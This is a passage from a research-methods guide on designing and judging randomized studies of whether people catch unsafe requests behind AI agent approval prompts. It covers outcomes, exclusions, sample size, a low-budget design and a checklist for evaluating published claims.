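- the wrongful refusal rate, which must not rise by more than two percentage points with the new prompt
- how much of the work each person finished, and the total time spent on prompts
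- the share of people in each group who let nothing unsafe through
- confidence, and whether the person suspected a planted request

The two-point margin is easy to test because each person answers nearly sixty legitimate requests. Even with strong clustering, the study would measure the difference in wrongful refusals to within about one point.

Some participants will probably suspect a planted request. *SusBench* (2025) inserted manipulative designs into real shopping and booking sites, then asked participants before the debriefing whether anything had seemed unusual. Four (13.8%) said they had suspected the researchers. A similar share would be tolerable here, and the researcher would keep those people in the main analysis.

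The plan excludes people for only three reasons: the software failed to show them the unsafe request, they made no serious attempt at the work (no edits and no test runs in the first twenty minutes), or the recording shows that an AI tool was answering for them. Attention checks are not enough to detect AI tools. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites work by Westwood in which a simple AI respondent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. The study should therefore run in a remote desktop that records typing and pointer movements.

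Participants probably seldom hand the prompts to an AI. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with 712,930 studies they had completed on the research site Prolific. They had used ChatGPT in 1% of the studies, and 5% of the people accounted for 64% of those cases. Use was more common in longer and better-paid studies, so the rate could be higher here. If 1% of participants handed the prompts to an AI that refused every dangerous command, the catch rate would rise by less than one percentage point, and by about the same amount with either prompt.

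In the registered analysis, the researcher compares the two catch rates using a logistic regression that adjusts for the position and kind of request, and reports the difference in percentage points with a 95% interval. The researcher looks at the results once, after the last session. A further analysis fits the mixed-effects model to every unsafe request and adds a term for whether the person had already been shown one. The researcher also reports how many people started, left early and finished under each prompt, and recalculates the main result assuming that everyone who left would have approved the unsafe request.

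This study can estimate how much the lead changes between prompts 5 and 55 only to within about 8 points. It can rule out the total loss of a large lead, but not a modest decline. The return group gives similar precision if 150 of its 200 people per prompt come back. People in this group see no unsafe request in the first session, so nothing has put them on alert before the second.

At $40 an hour, the sessions would cost about $114,000. For the field check, the researcher would then plant the same twelve requests in the daily work of consenting users, again assigning the two prompts at random. The plan needs few changes to test an email agent. Participants could clear a small firm's inbox, and the unsafe requests could be to forward a contract to the wrong person or delete the only copy of an invoice.

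### What a small budget can buy

A researcher with about $3,000 could run 80 one-hour sessions of forty prompts each, with one unsafe request near the end. *Sample Size Justification* accepts limited resources as a reason for a sample size, but the researcher should still work out beforehand what the sample can show.

Splitting the 80 people between two prompts would be a poor use of them. With 40 in each group, the study could reliably detect a rise in the catch rate from 13.6% to 40%, but would be likely to miss a much smaller one. If 5 of the 40 people in one group refused the request, that prompt's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5.5% to 26%.

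Giving all 80 participants the same prompt is more informative. If 10 of them refuse, the 95% interval for the refusal rate runs from about 7% to 22%. That would be strong evidence against a company's claim that the prompt stops most dangerous actions, at least for similar people doing similar work. A small study is much more useful for refuting a claim of strong protection than for choosing between two weak prompts.

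The cheap version can't show whether a different prompt would do better, whether people became less careful during the session, which kinds of request they miss most, or what happens a week later. Without a field check, it also can't show how much the invented project lowered the catch rate.

### Judging a published claim

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 general guidelines that readers can also use to assess finished studies. The table below covers the faults that matter most in tests of approval prompts. "Too high" means the study probably overstates the catch rate.

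| Design feature | What to look for | Likely direction of error | How the fault shows in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover task | A job with its own goal, and neutral wording before it | Too high if people knew to look for danger | Participants "reviewed" or "supervised" requests and had no other work |
| Prevalence | One or two unsafe requests among dozens, or a separate result for the first | Too high if unsafe requests were common | Half the requests were malicious, or there is only an average over many |
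| Position and length | Unsafe requests after people have settled in | Too high if all came early | A session of ten or twenty prompts, or no positions given |
| Wrongful refusals | The rate for legitimate requests in the same sessions | Makes an interface that only increases suspicion look good | A catch rate or "accuracy" alone |
| Stakes | People's own projects, or pay that depends on the result | Often too low, especially for conspicuous warnings | Invented files and a flat fee |
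| Actions counted | Every unsafe action that went ahead, with or without a prompt | Either way | The number of prompts differs between interfaces, and the result is a share of prompts |
| Assignment | Random, with the numbers who started and finished | Either way | Very uneven groups, extra recruits in one group, or users who chose their own setting |
| Order of interfaces | A separate result for the interface each person used first | Either way | One pooled result for people who used both |
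| Variety of requests | Several kinds, with a result for each | Too high if all were blatant, too low if nobody could have recognized them | One example and no total |
| Repeated decisions | An analysis that groups decisions by person | Too much certainty, even if the estimate is right | Hundreds of decisions from a few dozen people, with very narrow intervals |
| Sample size | A power calculation and an interval for the difference | Misses real effects and exaggerates those it finds | "No significant difference" presented as "no difference" |
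| Exclusions | Rules that ignore how fast people answered prompts | Too high if hasty people were removed | Many people dropped for speed or failed attention checks |
| Preregistration | A dated plan that names the main outcome | Usually makes the effect look too large if absent | Many outcomes measured, one emphasized, and no reason given for choosing it |
| Check against real use | The same unsafe requests planted in ordinary work | Unknown without it | A high or low approval rate offered as proof of carelessness or care |
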